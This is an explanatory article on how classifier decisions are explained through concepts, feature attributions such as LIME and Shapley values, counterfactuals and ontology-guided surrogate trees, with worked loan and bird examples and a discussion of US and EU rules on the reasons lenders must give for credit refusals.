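# Explaining Classifier Decisions Through Categories, Features and Concepts, and Where Such Explanations Mislead

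## What it means to explain a decision by naming categories

A classifier is a computer system that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications, and naturalists use them to identify birds from photographs. A modern classifier usually learns its rules from examples, and even its builders cannot read the resulting arithmetic as a set of reasons. Explainable artificial intelligence is the research field that tries to explain why such a system produced a given output. Many of these explanations use familiar terms: the input variables that mattered, the broader class an item belongs to, or visible attributes such as a bird's streaked breast.

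Decisions were easier to explain in older systems. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could show a doctor which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. People had written those rules in medical terms, so the words for an explanation existed before the program ran. For a classifier trained on examples, the only words available in advance are the names of its inputs and classes.

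### A loan classifier and a bird classifier

The examples throughout are two invented classifiers. The loan classifier takes one row of a table for each applicant, with four input variables: yearly income, existing debt, years of credit history, and missed payments in the last two years. Its classes are "loan granted" and "loan refused". The bird classifier takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs the name of a species, such as "song sparrow". Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the input has 150,528 numbers.

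The table's column names can be used to explain a refusal. A bank can tell an applicant that three missed payments counted against her, and she will understand what that means. Even in this case, the columns only roughly match the terms people reason in, since a loan officer would probably think about debt relative to income, and no column holds that ratio.

The names of the bird classifier's inputs don help explain its decisions. One input is the red value of the pixel in row 112, column 87. That pixel may show a breast feather in one photograph and a patch of sky in the next, so no everyday word fits it. To explain the label "song sparrow", a person has to use words that don't name inputs, such as "beak", "streaked" or "bird", and show that they correspond to something in the classifier's computation. Any such unit with a human name is a concept, whether or not the classifier receives it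 as an input.

### Vocabulary, mapping and selection

Every explanation of this kind has a vocabulary of concepts it may use and a mapping that links each concept to something in the classifier, such as an input column or a pattern of activity inside a network. It also has a rule for selecting the few terms that the user will see. For the loan classifier, the vocabulary can be the four column names, the mapping links each name to its column, and the rule might be to show the two variables whose change would most alter the result.

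Users can't easily tell when the vocabulary is missing something the classifier relies on. Suppose the bird classifier separates ducks from sparrows largely by the water in the background, but the vocabulary covers only parts of birds. Even if the mapping and the selection are good, every explanation will be about parts such as beaks and feet, and it will look complete.

Adding finer terms does not always improve the mapping from cases to terms, and can make it less accurate. *Category Design Issues and Implications*, a chapter of an online textbook, retells a case from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star about the International Classification of Diseases, which requires doctors to assign every death to exactly one of thousands of causes. Doctors often lack the evidence to choose so precisely, and they sometimes record a wrong cause to finish the form.

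The mapping from terms to the classifier's internal signals can also be wrong even when the terms are well chosen. An engineer may attach the term "red breast" to a signal that rises for anything red, including berries. A user who sees a red-breasted bird in the photograph finds the explanation convincing, because she can check whether the term fits the photograph but not whether it fits the signal.

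An explanation's choice of terms can mislead even when every term is correct. "It has wings and a beak" is true of a song sparrow and of every other species the classifier could have chosen, so it doesn't explain why the classifier chose song sparrow. Explanations have to leave some terms out, because nobody can use a list of forty, but any omitted term may be the one that decided the classification.

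### "Is a kind of" and "has as an attribute"

Explanations rely mainly on two relations between the concepts in a vocabulary. One is "is a kind of", which links a narrower category to a broader one. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, used this relation to define a taxonomy, in which each category below the top lies entirely within one other category and makes up only part of it. A song sparrow is a kind of sparrow, a sparrow is a kind of bird, and a bird is a kind of animal. The relation carries over from step to step, so a song sparrow is also a kind of animal.

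The relation "has as an attribute" links a category to a property or a part. A robin has a red breast, and a bird has wings. People expect a category's attributes to hold for the categories below it in the taxonomy, so someone who hears that an animal is a bird will assume it has wings and feathers. This expectation often holds only roughly; for example, penguins are birds but cannot fly.

The two relations give different kinds of explanation. Moving up a taxonomy replaces a detailed term with a more general one, so a late card payment and a late mortgage payment both become "missed payments". This makes the explanation shorter but less informative. Naming an attribute gives useful evidence for the label only if the rival classes mostly lack that attribute.

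### Which words people reach for

An object can have several correct names in a taxonomy, and people do not treat them alike. Rosch and colleagues gave 200 students the names of objects at three levels of generality and had them list attributes. They kept the attributes listed by at least six of the twenty students who saw each name, then had judges correct the lists. "Furniture" had no common attributes. "Table", "lamp" and "chair" averaged 7.0 common attributes, and narrower names such as "kitchen table" averaged 7.8. Nearly all the increase came between the broadest level and the middle one, which the researchers named the basic level.

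In a later experiment, students wrote down names for pictures of 54 objects. In each of three conditions, at least 530 of about 540 answers were basic-level names. This was true even when the set contained two kinds of each object, which only narrower names could distinguish. Most of the students' peers could match the narrower names to the pictures when asked, so ignorance of those names does not explain the pattern.

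Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level using a measure called cue validity. The validity of an attribute as a cue to a category is the number of times the two occur together, divided by the number of times the attribute occurs. Suppose a guide to animals includes 200 birds, 10 of which are sparrows, and that all the birds have feathers and no other animals do. Feathers then have a validity of 200/200 = 1 for "bird" and 10/200 = 0.05 for "sparrow". A category's total cue validity is the sum of its attributes' validities, which can exceed 1 and so is not a probability. The total is low for "animal" because animals have few attributes in common, and low for "sparrow" because sparrows share most of their attributes with other birds.

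For these students, "bird" was the basic level. It already had 14 common attributes in the corrected lists, and the names one step down, such as "sparrow" and "eagle", averaged only 16. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the narrower names to be basic, following anthropologists' work on plant and animal names. A bird classifier therefore answers below the level at which most people name what they see, and its explanations have to draw distinctions that many users do not ordinarily make.

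Experts often use more specific names in their own field. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, showed pictures of birds and dogs to twelve bird experts and twelve dog experts, each with at least ten years' experience. Outside their own field, participants used basic names on 76% of trials (a birdwatcher shown a beagle would usually say "dog"), and nobody said "animal". Bird experts shown birds gave specific names such as "robin" on 74% of trials. Dog experts shown dogs named the breed on only 40%, perhaps because their work centres on handling and breeding one or two breeds. The groups were small, but the bird experts named birds very differently from dogs.

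Tanaka and Taylor also recorded what people know at each level, which matters for choosing an explanation's vocabulary. When participants listed parts for "bird" or "dog", they qualified only 14% of them. For the narrower categories they qualified 78%, writing "floppy ears" instead of "ears", for example. A list of unqualified parts will therefore do little to distinguish one kind of sparrow from another. Bird experts also listed about five behaviours for each kind of bird, such as feeding habits and habitat, while novices listed about three. Much of that knowledge is not visible in a single photograph, so the terms an expert would most like to hear may not correspond to anything in the classifier's input.

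Some members of a category also fit it better than others. For *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975), 400 students listed the attributes of 120 items from six broad categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles. Four of the categories had a single attribute common to all 20 of their items, and the other two had none. Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then measured how central an item was by adding up the weights of its attributes. People rated the items with high sums as the best examples, or prototypes, of their category. Among furniture, chairs were rated highest and telephones lowest.

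A short list of attributes seldom defines an everyday category. The explanation "a vehicle, because it has wheels" fits cars but not sleds. Naming a category can also mislead because people fill in what they are not told. Rosch and colleagues noted that people exaggerate the links between attributes and treat what is true of many members as true of all. A user who hears that the classifier "recognised a bird" may assume it detected feathers, wings and a beak, even if it responded only to a patch of colour.

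Prototypes depend on similarity, which may be too weak a basis for categories. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985) that any two things share countless attributes, so a count of shared attributes depends on which ones are included. In their view, people's knowledge of how things work determines which attributes count, much as a theory does in science. In the loan case, a missed payment and a recent job loss do not resemble each other, but they belong together under "signs of a risky borrower" because people have a view of how borrowers come to default. A later critic replied that Murphy and Medin had conflated several problems, each of which either has no general solution or gains little from the comparison with theories.

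The argument matters for explanations even if it is only partly right. An applicant who reads "refused: unstable finances" takes it as a claim about causes, but the classifier may rely only on a statistical association. The basic-level findings offer little help with a term like "unstable finances", because Rosch and colleagues restricted their claims to concrete objects. To learn how general the wording of a loan refusal should be, a designer will have to test it on applicants.

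### Where explanations come from and how much they cover

An engineer can explain a finished classifier without changing it, by studying its inputs and outputs, or its internal activity, and producing a separate account of it. One common kind of account is a surrogate, a simple model such as a small decision tree that imitates the classifier and is shown to users in its place. Because the account is separate from the classifier, it can be wrong about it. Alternatively, the engineer can build the classifier to be readable from the start, as with concept bottleneck models, which must predict named concepts first and compute the label from those predictions. A readable classifier needs no separate account, but the names given to its parts may not describe what those parts do.

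Explanations also differ in scope. Some cover one decision, such as "Your application failed because of three missed payments", while others cover the whole system, such as "The bank refuses anyone with less than three years of credit history". An explanation of one decision can be accurate but useless to the next applicant, because a different variable may have decided her case. An explanation of the whole system has to be short enough to read, so it tends to omit exceptions.

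### Fidelity, faithfulness, understandability and simulatability

Four standards for judging an explanation recur in this field, and they are easy to confuse. Fidelity applies to surrogates. It is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the classifier:

fidelity = (number of cases with the same output) / (number of cases tested)

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it names the factors the classifier used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on systems that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness from the other qualities they want in an explanation. They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be one that no method can meet. On that view, an explanation that names the main factor but omits a minor one is still largely faithful.

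Measuring the remaining two standards requires tests with people. Understandability is how quickly and correctly people can read and apply an explanation. Simulatability is how well they can predict the classifier's outputs after seeing explanations.

An explanation can do well on three of these and fail on faithfulness, as an invented version of the loan case shows. Suppose the loan classifier has learned to refuse everyone with less than three years of credit history and approve everyone else. The bank's files include each applicant's age, but the classifier never receives it. The bank tests a surrogate, "refuse if the applicant is under 21", on 1,000 past applicants, all of whom opened their first credit account on their eighteenth birthday. In this group, the applicants under 21 are exactly those with less than three years of credit history.

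The explanation agrees with the classifier in all 1,000 cases, so its fidelity is 100%. It is easy to understand, and a clerk who has learned it will predict every one of those decisions correctly, so its simulatability on that group is also perfect. But it names a variable the classifier never read. A refused applicant of 20 will conclude that the bank discriminates by age, and may complain about the wrong thing.

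New applicants may expose the error. A 35-year-old woman who moved to the country a year ago has only one year of credit history there. The classifier rejects her, but the surrogate predicts a loan. If 50 of the next 1,000 applicants are newcomers like her and the rest resemble the old group, fidelity drops only to 95%, which still looks good, even though all 50 errors involve newcomers.

A surrogate can also mislead in the opposite way, by hiding a category that the classifier uses. A second bank's classifier might receive age and refuse everyone under 21, while its surrogate attributes the refusals to short credit history. If this surrogate also matches every output on the same 1,000 applicants, comparing outputs on those files cannot distinguish the two banks. An auditor could distinguish them by rerunning each classifier with only an applicant's credit history changed, then with only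 the age changed. That requires access to the classifier, which a refused applicant does not normally have.

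## Naming the input variables behind a decision

An auditor can learn something about how a variable affected a loan classifier's decision by changing that variable and rerunning the classifier. Attribution methods use such reruns to give each variable a number. An attribution of −12 for heavy credit use, for example, means that heavy credit use lowered the applicant's score by 12 points. The applicant usually sees only the names of the variables with the largest numbers. Which variables are named depends on choices she isn't told about, such as how the method treats two variables that nearly always move together, or whether it counts late payments as one reason or two.

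### A linear model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME needs no access to a classifier's inner workings. It relies on the idea that even a complicated classifier may behave roughly like a weighted sum near a particular input.

Suppose a photograph of a song sparrow divides into three patches: the head, the breast and the background. LIME greys out random selections of patches and records the probability that the classifier gives to "song sparrow" each time. Some invented results:

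| Patches left visible | Probability of "song sparrow" |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| Breast and background | 0.8 |
| Head and background | 0.6 |
| Head and breast | 0.4 |
| None | 0 |

The weighted sum 0.1 × head + 0.3 × breast + 0.5 × background reproduces every row if each patch counts as 1 when visible and 0 when grey. The weights are the explanation, and in this case they show that the background mattered most. This is worrying if the classifier was expected to rely on the bird.

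Real outputs seldom fit so neatly, so LIME looks for the weights with the smallest total error:

error = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered input, f(z) is the classifier's output for it and g(z) is the weighted sum. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes altered inputs count for less as their distance D from the original grows, and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. A cap on the number of terms keeps the explanation short. Using 5,000 altered inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

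They also showed that LIME can expose a bad classifier. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and was right on 94% of posts held out from training. LIME traced one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Readers could see this problem from the list of words but not from the accuracy figure.

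Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the variables used in an explanation cannot account for some behaviour. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch explains the label, because the tone covers the whole image. A weighted sum may also fit badly when the classifier's output is strongly nonlinear near the input being explained. They suggested measuring the fit on the altered inputs and showing the result to the user.

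The weights also depend on the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with three or more missed payments, and an applicant has six. Within a narrow neighbourhood of five to seven missed payments, everyone is refused, so missed payments get a weight of zero even though they are the whole reason for the refusal. A neighbourhood that reaches down to two would give them a large weight.

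### Shares in a joint result

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a payoff among players who produced it together. In attribution, the players are the input variables, and the payoff is the difference between the classifier's output for this case and its average output. The method starts with no variables known, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. A variable's effect can depend on which variables were revealed before it, so the method averages that effect over every possible order.

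For n variables, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, write the share of variable i in a form equivalent to this:

φᵢ = Σ [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / [n × C(n−1, |T|)]

The sum runs over every set T of variables that leaves out i. Here v(T) is the expected output when only the variables in T are known, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose a set of that size from the variables other than i. Shapley values satisfy completeness, which means that the shares add up to the whole difference. They are also linear, so if a classifier's score is the sum of two scores, each variable's share is the sum of its shares in those two scores.

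With two variables there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to:

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(2)]

The difficulty lies in v(T), because most classifiers cannot run with a blank column and the method has to fill in a value for each unknown variable. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, whose SHAP software brought Shapley values into wide use, proposed in 2017 to choose these values according to the correlations in the data. Because that was hard to compute, they drew the missing values independently of the known ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was itself the right method.

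### A variable and its exact copy

Suppose a bank stores each applicant's repayment record twice, in columns x1 and x2. A clean record is 1 and a bad one is −1, and half the applicants have each. The classifier outputs x1 and ignores x2. For an applicant with a clean record, the output is 1 and the average output is 0, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the two columns.

Both methods give the same values for three of the four expected outputs: v(∅) = 0, v(1) = 1 and v(1,2) = 1. They differ in v(2), the expected output when only the copy is known.

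If the method fills in x1 from the observed correlation, then x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, and v(2) = 1:

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

φ₂ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

If the method instead draws x1 independently from all applicants, it gets 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so v(2) = 0:

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1

φ₂ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

The example is adapted from Janzing and colleagues, who used the values 0 and 1, which halves every number.

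Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, matches independent filling to the question of how the output would change if someone set a variable to another value, which suits an engineer looking for a fault. Filling by correlation shows how the expected output changes once someone observes the variable. The copy, x2, is very informative in that sense because it predicts the output perfectly, even though editing it would do nothing. The taxonomy endorses Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi's recommendation that every paper reporting Shapley values state which version it computed.

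Janzing and colleagues favour independent filling because a share above zero should mean that the classifier depends on the variable. They treat the inputs as causes of the output inside the computer, regardless of what causes what in applicants' lives. Setting one input by hand does not change the others, so the others should keep their usual distribution. The researchers therefore do not need a theory of how income affects debt.

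Independent filling runs the classifier on cases that never occur, in this example applicants whose record is clean in one column and bad in the other. A real classifier has had no training on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses both this problem and a drawback of filling by correlation. Filling by correlation requires an additional model of how the variables relate, and that model can also be wrong.

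*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another option, which is to set each variable by hand but let the change carry through to any variables that depend on it in the world. In the bank's files, x2 is the copy, so overwriting it leaves x1 unchanged and the shares are again 1 and 0. If x2 were the original and x1 the copy, a change to x2 would reach the classifier through x1, and each would get ½. To use this method, the bank must know which variable influences the other, which is much harder to determine for income and debt than for two database columns.

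### Counting late payments once or twice

Even when everyone agrees on the attributions, the stated reasons depend on how the explanation groups the variables. Suppose a refused applicant has these:

| Variable | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Credit utilisation (the share of her available credit in use) | −12 |
| Income | −10 |
| Recent late payments | −9 |
| Older late payments | −8 |

A notice with room for two reasons will list credit utilisation and income. It will omit her payment history, although late payments lowered her score by 17 points in total. If the bank combines the last two rows under "payment history", that becomes the leading reason at −17, credit utilisation comes second at −12, and income drops off the notice, even though the classifier and its four attributions have not changed.

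Other groupings are just as defensible. Credit utilisation and income both affect whether she can afford the repayments. Grouped as "ability to repay", they total −22 and rank ahead of payment history. A bank that wanted to avoid mentioning late payments could split them by year into four columns worth about −4 each, and none would reach the top two. Fixing the hierarchy of terms before computing attributions makes such choices harder to abuse. The loan tree in Trepan Reloaded, a method for building surrogates, uses such a hierarchy.

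The method can score a group by adding up its members' attributions or by treating the group as one player from the start, and the two scores can differ. Suppose a bank deducts 12 points only from applicants who have all three of recent late payments, older late payments and high credit utilisation, and the comparison is with an applicant who has none of these. The deduction applies only once the last of the three problems is revealed. Each problem comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets −4, and the two kinds of late payment give payment history a total of −8, against −4 for utilisation. If the two kinds of late payment enter as one player, payment history and utilisation each come last half the time, so both get −6.

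The two calculations differ because the deduction depends on a combination of variables inside and outside the group. On a scorecard that adds separate points for each variable, they give the same answer. For more complicated classifiers, a bank that reports a figure for "payment history" should state how it calculated that figure.

Grouping settles the dispute over the duplicated column. Under the single heading "repayment record", x1 and x2 receive a total attribution of 1, however the method fills in missing values. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping with a proof that attributions to single variables fail for some extremely simple functions when just one group of variables is correlated, and with a positive result for attributions to groups. But its networks learn their groups from data, so a group may not match anything an applicant could name.

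### What American lenders must tell applicants

Regulation B, the US federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Citing the lender's internal standards or a score below the pass mark is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the rule, explains the duty in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The bureau requires no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even when their relevance is not obvious to the applicant; the bureau's example is "age of automobile". A lender does not have to explain how a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that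 the period was too short.

The requirement to name factors actually scored affects which version of Shapley values a lender should choose. If the calculation fills in left-out values using correlations between columns, the lender could cite x2, a column its classifier never used. Filling in each value independently of the other columns avoids that error, but it does not determine which applicants to compare with.

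The commentary itself accepts more than one comparison. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or just above the pass mark, or below the average of all applicants. An invented scorecard shows how these can disagree:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 30 |
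| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 50 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 15 points short on income and 10 on payment history, so income comes first. If she is compared with all applicants instead, she is 10 points short on income and 20 on payment history, so payment history comes first. For a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are the Shapley values with independent filling, using the averages of the chosen comparison group. The CFPB also permits any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison, which gives lenders considerable freedom.

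Many lenders start from the ten sample forms in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The first form includes a checklist of reasons, some of which already combine several variables. One is that debts are too high relative to income, a ratio that the loan classifier's table does not contain. Another combines past and present late payments to other lenders, much like the "payment history" heading above.

The bureau issued two circulars on how these duties apply to newer scoring systems. In Circular 2022-03, it said that a lender using a complex algorithm still had to give the applicant specific reasons, and that the algorithm's complexity was no excuse for failing to do so. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the sample checklist if that item didn't describe the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

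The circulars were among 67 documents that the bureau withdrew that day. The bureau cited its current policy against issuing guidance and did not question the documents' conclusions, according to *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a summary from the consumer-law organisation NCLC. The bureau may reinstate some of them after a review. Since the circulars only interpreted Regulation B, the duty to give specific and accurate reasons remains in the regulation and its commentary, but lenders no longer have the bureau's guidance on how that duty applies to machine learning.

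### Explanations under European law

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, the company told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and the information it sent her indicated very good credit standing. An Austrian court later found clear signs that this information was false. If so, the explanation she received was easy to understand but described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

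In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in CK's position a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a year of other scores so that she could check the answer. The CJEU held that a complex formula alone would not count as an explanation. It suggested that the company might meet its duty by telling CK how much different personal data would have changed the result.

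A short explanation is easier to follow but harder to check, and trade secrets make checking even harder. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would expose a trade secret. An applicant may therefore have to rely on a judge to confirm that the explanation she received is true.

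Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right for people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system. They can ask the organisation that used it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it may add little to the GDPR for fully automated credit decisions.

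It is now less clear when the right under Article 86 starts to apply. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and does not include Article 86 among the exceptions, so on its wording the right already applies. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply to stand-alone uses only from 2 December 2027, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment as one of those uses. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until then, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. Until a court settles the point, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

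### Stand-ins for protected traits

An accurate reason can still hide what a decision does in practice. Suppose a lender's classifier never receives an applicant's ethnicity but does receive her postcode, in a city where neighbourhoods divide along ethnic lines. The postcode is then a proxy, a variable that stands in for another because the two are correlated. A notice that lists "area of residence" as a reason names a factor the lender scored, but she can't learn from it whether the lender is in effect sorting people by ethnicity.

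Attribution methods differ in how they treat proxies. An auditor can add ethnicity to the table as an extra column that the classifier ignores. With independent filling, ethnicity's attribution is always zero. With correlation-based filling, ethnicity gets a share of the credit, and if it matched postcode perfectly, the two would split the credit equally, like the repayment record and its copy. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes a dispute over this "indirect influence". Philip Adler and colleagues think a method should detect it, while Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly find it paradoxical to credit a variable that has no effect on the output.

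A nonzero share for ethnicity is a useful warning for an auditor looking for discrimination, but it does not establish why the postcode matters, because postcodes also track house prices and local unemployment. A share of zero is not evidence of fairness, because the method would have returned zero however the classifier used the postcode. Comparing refusal rates between ethnic groups with similar finances is a more direct test, but it requires data on ethnicity that a lender may not have. Proxies also affect how people judge a system. In an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, explanations that named proxies for race and gender led users to trust a classifier they would otherwise have rejected.

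### Opposite behaviour, same attribution

People often read a negative attribution for income as advice to earn more. Consider two invented classifiers that use income alone, with equal numbers of applicants at each level:

| Income | Score from classifier A | Score from classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30 | 70 |
| 30,000 | 40 | 60 |
| 40,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 50,000 | 80 | 40 |
| 60,000 | 100 | 80 |

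Models A and B both have an average score of 60. An applicant who earns 40,000 scores 50 under either model, so her income has an attribution of −10 in both. If her income rises to 50,000, her score goes up by 30 points under A and down by 10 under B.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any attribution and any pattern of behaviour near the applicant's case, a flexible enough family of models contains one that has both. The result covers every method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values. Someone who knows only the attribution can do no better than guess whether a higher income would help. The theorem does not apply to methods that report only the slope near the case, because they are not complete, but they share LIME's problem with neighbourhoods.

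A reader could fairly object that no sensible bank would use classifier B. *Sum-of-Parts* makes the related point that the theorem depends on complex functions with many bends. A bank can require that a higher income never lowers the score, which rules out B and lets the applicant trust at least the direction of the advice. Even then, an attribution of −10 does not tell her that a raise to 50,000 would gain her 30 points. Rerunning the classifier with an income of 50,000 would show this directly.

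### What an applicant can do with a reason

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed giving people the results of such reruns instead of attributions. A counterfactual explanation describes a change, ideally the smallest possible, that would have produced a different outcome. For example, "You would have received the loan if your income had been 45,000." The CJEU later suggested something similar for CK. Such an explanation avoids the problem with the two classifiers above because the change it describes has been tested.

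Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argued that both kinds of explanation share a weakness in that they highlight a few variables and withhold the rest, based on assumptions that are easy to overlook. One assumption is that a change in a variable corresponds to something a person can do. But an applicant can lower her credit utilisation in two very different ways, by paying off debt or by opening another card, and she can do nothing about older late payments except wait.

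Another assumption concerns how to compare changes in different variables. To decide whether 5,000 more in income is a smaller change than one fewer late payment, a lender needs a common scale, usually based on how much each variable varies in the training data. That variation is a poor guide to the effort a particular applicant would need. A nurse on a fixed pay scale may need several years to get a raise that is small relative to the spread of incomes in the data.

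Changing a variable can also have effects outside the decision. An applicant who sells her car to reduce her debts may lose her job, and with it her income, if she needs the car for work. The classifier may also have changed by the time she reapplies, so she may meet the old target and still be refused. Barocas and colleagues add that such explanations assume that increasing a variable always moves the classifier's decision in the same direction, which is not true of B. They note that the explanations also assume a yes-or-no outcome, whereas lenders often vary the interest rate as well.

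*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* anticipates some of these objections. It recommends giving several different counterfactuals when one would be too narrow, and calculating changes in income together with changes in career so that the combination is plausible. These measures help most when the lender knows a lot about the applicant. They also let the lender decide which changes count as realistic, and Barocas and colleagues object to the unchecked power that such choices give decision-makers.

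A lender could limit its own discretion by offering a longer list of options and promising to honour them for a fixed period. But a longer list lets outsiders work out more about the classifier, which the lender may want to keep secret from competitors and from applicants trying to game it.

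## Decision trees that prefer general terms from an ontology

Attributions and counterfactuals explain one decision at a time. A bank that wants to show how its loan classifier treats applicants in general can fit a surrogate decision tree to it. A decision tree is a branching chart of tests. The reader starts at the top, follows the branch that matches the applicant at each test ("more than two missed payments?"), and ends at a leaf that gives the outcome.

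Methods for fitting a decision tree to a classifier usually pick the tests that best reproduce the classifier's outputs, regardless of the terms they contain. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, proposed that people would understand a tree better if its tests used more general terms. Their method, Trepan Reloaded, measures generality with an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a domain and which ones fall under others.

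### How Trepan copies a classifier

Trepan Reloaded modifies Trepan, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced in the 1990s to explain neural networks. Trepan needs only a classifier's outputs, so it works with any kind of classifier. It starts by running the classifier on the training examples and recording the label each one gets. It doesn't use the true outcomes, because a good surrogate has to reproduce the classifier's mistakes too.

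Trepan then looks for the variable that best separates the applicants whom the classifier refuses from those it accepts. It measures how mixed a group S is by its entropy:

H(S) = − Σ (|S_c| / |S|) × log₂(|S_c| / |S|)

The sum runs over the classes, and S_c is the part of the group that the classifier puts in class c. With two classes, entropy is 0 when everyone gets the same outcome and 1 when the group divides evenly. The information gain of a variable X is the amount by which splitting the group on X lowers the entropy:

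IG(X, S) = H(S) − Σ (|S_j| / |S|) × H(S_j)

Here S_j is the part of the group in which X has the value j. Suppose the classifier refuses 50 of 100 applicants, which gives an entropy of 1. Fifty of the applicants have missed payments, and the classifier refuses 45 of them and 5 of the other 50. Each set of 50 has an entropy of 0.47, so missed payments have an information gain of 0.53.

The variable with the highest gain goes at the top of the tree. Trepan repeats the search within each branch, starting with the branches that have the most room for improvement. It stops when nearly everyone in each branch gets the same outcome, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

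Few real examples remain deep in a tree. Perhaps only 12 people in the bank's files have a low income, heavy debt and a short credit history. Trepan generates more applicants who meet those conditions, drawing their other values from distributions in the data, and has the classifier label them too. This gives it more evidence for choosing the next test, although unrealistic generated applicants cause the same problem as in independent filling.

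A bank could also learn a tree directly from its records, without a classifier. Confalonieri and colleagues tried this with C4.5, a standard tree-learning program. On loan data, the C4.5 tree matched the true outcomes in 80.48% of test cases, compared with 82.43% for trees from Trepan. The C4.5 tree was also about twice as complex, on a measure that combines the number of leaves with the number of branches leading to them.

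### Adjusting the gain for generality

To use Trepan Reloaded, someone first matches the columns of the table to concepts in the ontology. The program then counts each concept's subconcepts. The count includes the concept itself, every narrower concept, and an "empty" concept that logicians place beneath all the others. General concepts have high counts and therefore low information content, IC:

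IC(X) = 1 − log(subconcepts of X) / log(all subconcepts in the ontology)

Trepan Reloaded uses this number to scale down the ordinary gain:

adjusted gain = (1 − IC(X)) × IG(X, S)

A variable that is absent from the ontology gets an adjusted gain of zero, however closely it tracks the classifier's outputs.

For an illustration, take an ontology with 13 subconcepts in total. Gender has four of them: gender, male, female and the empty concept. Marital status has only two, because the ontology lists nothing narrower under it. The gains are invented:

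| Variable | Subconcepts | IC | IG | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.054 |
| Marital status | 2 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.041 |

Trepan would choose marital status. Trepan Reloaded chooses gender, even though gender is the worse guide to what the classifier will do.

The published example mistakenly gives "Entity", which has 12 of the 13 subconcepts, an information content of 0.04, but the formula gives 1 − log 12 / log 13 = 0.03. *TREPAN Reloaded* (2019), an earlier conference version, has the same error.

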